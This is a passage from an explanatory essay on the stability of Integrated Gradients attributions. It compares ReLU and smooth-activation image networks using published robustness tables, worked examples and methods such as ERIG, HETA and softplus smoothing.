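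*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) gives a geometric explanation. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As an attacker moves the input along this surface, the output stays fixed, but the gradient turns faster the more sharply the surface curves. For the smoothed maximum above, the surface has a curvature of about 0.71β at a tie, or a radius of curvature of about 1.4/β. With β = 1000, moving 0.005 along the surface from the tie shifts the gradient from an even split between the two inputs to nearly all on one.

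This reasoning suggests a defence that reduces the curvature by replacing ReLU with a softplus of moderate sharpness. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the proposal by Dombrowski and colleagues this way.

The argument concerns a single gradient, but IG averages many along a path. Averaging reduces the instability without removing it. When the input changes, the part of the path near the baseline hardly moves, and gradient fluctuations at different points partly cancel.

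### Eleven networks compared

The study by Myana and colleagues includes plain IG among the methods it tests, so its tables allow a comparison between ReLU networks and smooth ones. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they drew 50 random perturbations, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1, and kept the worst result on three measures:

- the shift, which is the Euclidean distance between the old and new attributions
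- the shift per unit, which divides this by the distance between the two images
- the relative shift, which divides the proportional change in the attributions by the proportional change in the image.

They also ran an attack, which searched for the most damaging perturbation of the same size that left the predicted class unchanged. These are the results for plain IG:

| Network | Activation | Shift | Shift per unit | Relative shift | Shift under attack | Relative shift under attack |
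|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 0.031 | 30 | 2.04 | 117 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU, with smooth attention | 0.90 | 0.035 | 23 | 1.76 | 41 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 0.35 | 0.011 | 19 | 1.27 | 65 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 0.47 | 0.012 | 21 | 1.29 | 52 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 0.66 | 0.015 | 134 | 1.17 | 66 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 0.64 | 0.017 | 42 | 1.39 | 78 |

The two networks with ReLU have the largest shifts, with and without the attack. This isn't clear evidence against kinks, because the first two measures depend on scale. Doubling a network's output doubles every attribution and every shift without making the explanation less stable. The relative shift doesn't depend on scale, and by that measure the two ReLU networks fall in the middle for random perturbations. Under attack, one of them is the least stable of the six networks and the other is the most stable.

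Image size also makes the shift per unit harder to compare between networks. Dividing the first measure by the second gives the typical length of a perturbation, which ranges from about 22 for ResNet101 to 45 for EVA-02. A random change of up to 0.1 per pixel value has a length of about 22 in a colour image 224 pixels wide and 45 in one 448 pixels wide. The four smooth networks apparently received larger images than the two with ReLU, so their shifts were divided by larger numbers.

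The same calculation gives a single length of about 22 for five networks trained on photographs of cats and dogs. In their standard designs, ResNet-50 uses ReLU, MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6, which adds a second kink), and the other three use GELU.

| Network | Activation | Shift | Shift per unit | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 0.60 | 0.027 | 24 |
| MobileNetV2 | ReLU6 | 1.55 | 0.069 | 17 |
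| ConvNeXt-B | GELU | 0.26 | 0.012 | 12 |
| ViT-B | GELU | 0.61 | 0.027 | 10 |
| DINOv2-S | GELU | 0.17 | 0.0075 | 6 |

Here the smooth networks do better on the relative measure without exception. On the absolute measures, though, ViT-B is no steadier than ResNet-50.

I read the two tables together as weak evidence that IG is somewhat steadier on smooth networks, because there are only eleven networks and they also differ in architecture, training and size. Training one architecture twice, once with ReLU and once with GELU, would be a much better test. The attack may also understate the problem for ReLU. It needs second derivatives, which are 0 in a ReLU network, so Myana and colleagues used softplus during the search and then measured the result on the original network. This search can miss the original network's worst case.

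### Stability at the expense of an axiom

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), which Myana and colleagues propose, is far more stable than IG. Its shifts on the six ImageNet networks are about 1,600 to 16,000 times smaller. They say the gains are as large on ReLU networks as on smooth ones, but these gains are measured by comparing ERIG with other methods, so they don't show whether kinks make IG unstable.

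ERIG follows the same straight path. At each step it divides the change in output among the inputs, giving input i a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the partial derivative and τ is a temperature set by the user. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal. The stability bound has two parts. The first resembles the theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues and involves the Lipschitz constants of F and its gradient, and the second shrinks as τ grows.

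Equal shares are very stable because they don't depend on the gradient, and ERIG moves the attributions partway toward them. Suppose the running example has a third input that doesn't affect F. The squared slopes are then 4, 1 and 0 wherever the ReLU is on. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, the attributions at (1, 1, 1) are 1.23, 0.45 and 0.32. The third input gets 16% of the credit for an output it can't affect, which violates the dummy axiom.

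ERIG does not remove the discontinuity. For max(x₁, x₂) with τ = 3, the share of x₁ still jumps from 0.42 to 0.58 as the input passes (1, 1), whereas with IG it jumps from 0 to 1.

ERIG did about as well as the best competing methods when the tests removed or restored pixels in order of attribution. Those tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so a method that gives pixels nearly equal shares of the attribution can still score well. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't make an explanation faithful.

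### Kinks, curvature and flat regions

Kinks, curvature and flat regions have different effects, though papers on unstable attributions often mention them together. All the examples below use baseline (0, 0).

| Situation | Function | Change of input | Attribution of x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path crosses a kink | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) | 1.333 to 1.351 | 2 to 2.02 |
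| Path almost runs along a kink | \|x₁ − x₂\| | (1, 1.001) to (1, 0.999) | −1 to 1 | 0.001 to 0.001 |
| Gradient varies rapidly, no kink | sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))/1000 | (1, 1) to (1, 0.99686) | 1 to about 0 | 0 to about 0 |
| Path stays in a flat region | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (0.2, 0.2) to (0.21, 0.2) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |

In the sine example, changing one input by 0.3% removes all of the attribution, although the function is analytic.

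In a ReLU network, the distinction between kinks and curvature is partly a matter of scale. The gradient changes only at the kinks, so they have the effect that curvature has in a smooth network. Replacing each ReLU with a softplus whose bend is much narrower than the perturbation would remove every kink but leave the attributions almost as unstable, because their stability depends on how much the gradient changes over the distance the input moves, whether in jumps or continuously.

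Myana and colleagues blame irregular gradients in this broader sense, and cite earlier findings that gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper. Their data partly support this. Across 36 combinations of network and method, the noisiness of an attribution map had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the two absolute measures of instability. However, noise and absolute shifts both grow with the size of the attributions, so they would correlate anyway. The correlation with the relative measure was only about 0.5, and it fell to about 0.2 without ERIG.

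### Near-zero attributions in smooth networks

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* objects to zero attributions in flat regions, using the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). The ReLU's input rises from −4 to −2, so the output stays at 0 and both attributions are 0. But raising x₁ from 0 to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

The paper argues that smooth activation functions have the same weakness, because their slopes are tiny for very negative inputs. Working out its example confirms this. Each input gets an attribution of 0.054 with softplus at β = 1, and −0.023 with GELU, which dips slightly below zero in this range. Switching from ReLU to GELU therefore doesn't prevent near-zero attributions.

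As in the ReLU case, the output barely changes between the baseline and the input, which leaves little to divide among the input features. The attributions are also stable, and they would be larger with a baseline on the other side of the bend.

HETA's remedy includes a term based on second derivatives, which doesn't help in this example. ReLU's second derivative is also 0 at the input. Softplus has a slope of 0.119 and a second derivative of 0.105 there, and both shrink at the same rate further from the bend. HETA also measures the effect of masking a token, which can detect an effect that derivatives miss.

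Flat regions can still distort relative measures of stability. With softplus at β = 10, each attribution in the example is about 10⁻¹⁰. Raising the softplus's input by 0.1 multiplies the attribution by about 2.7, so the relative change is large even though the attribution remains practically zero.

### Is the smoothed model still the same model?

If a developer trains a network with a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU, IG explains the network that people actually use. Someone can also replace ReLU with softplus after training, just to compute the explanation. The objection that the smoothed model is a different model applies only to this second case.

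How serious this is depends on β. As β grows, the attributions converge to those of the ReLU network if the path only crosses kinks, but the extra stability near a tie also disappears. At (1, 0.99), the smoothed max(x₁, x₂) with β = 10 gives attributions of 0.512 and 0.483, while the ReLU version gives 1 and 0. The output changes by 0.995 in the smoothed version and by 1 in the original, so comparing outputs would not reveal how much the attributions differ.

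A compromise is to run the original network forwards and smooth only the slopes used in the backward pass. *Playing the Network Backward* makes a similar choice for the temperature in its method, because recalculating everything at the new temperature would change the forward pass it is meant to explain. With softplus slopes, however, the result is no longer the gradient of F, so completeness can fail. In the running example with β = 1, the attributions would sum to 1.814 instead of 2.

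Averaging IG over noisy copies of the input does not change the network. Myana and colleagues tried this with 10 copies and 20 steps each, which takes as many gradients as ordinary IG with 200 steps. The shift fell on all six ImageNet networks, from 0.69 to 0.28 on ResNet101 and from 0.64 to 0.18 on DeiT3. The relative shift improved on only three, and on ResNet101 it rose from 30 to 141. Using ten random copies adds sampling error, which may be part of the reason. The average also describes a neighbourhood of the input rather than the input itself.

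The smoothed attribution can be more sensible than the original when the inputs are imprecise. In the example at (1, 0.99), x₁ gets all the credit under the original function because it is larger by 0.01. If the measurements are only accurate to 0.05, that difference is too small to be meaningful, and a nearly even split is more sensible. But if the values are exact and the goal is to explain what the deployed network computed, the correct attributions are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, even though they would reverse if x₂ rose by 0.02.
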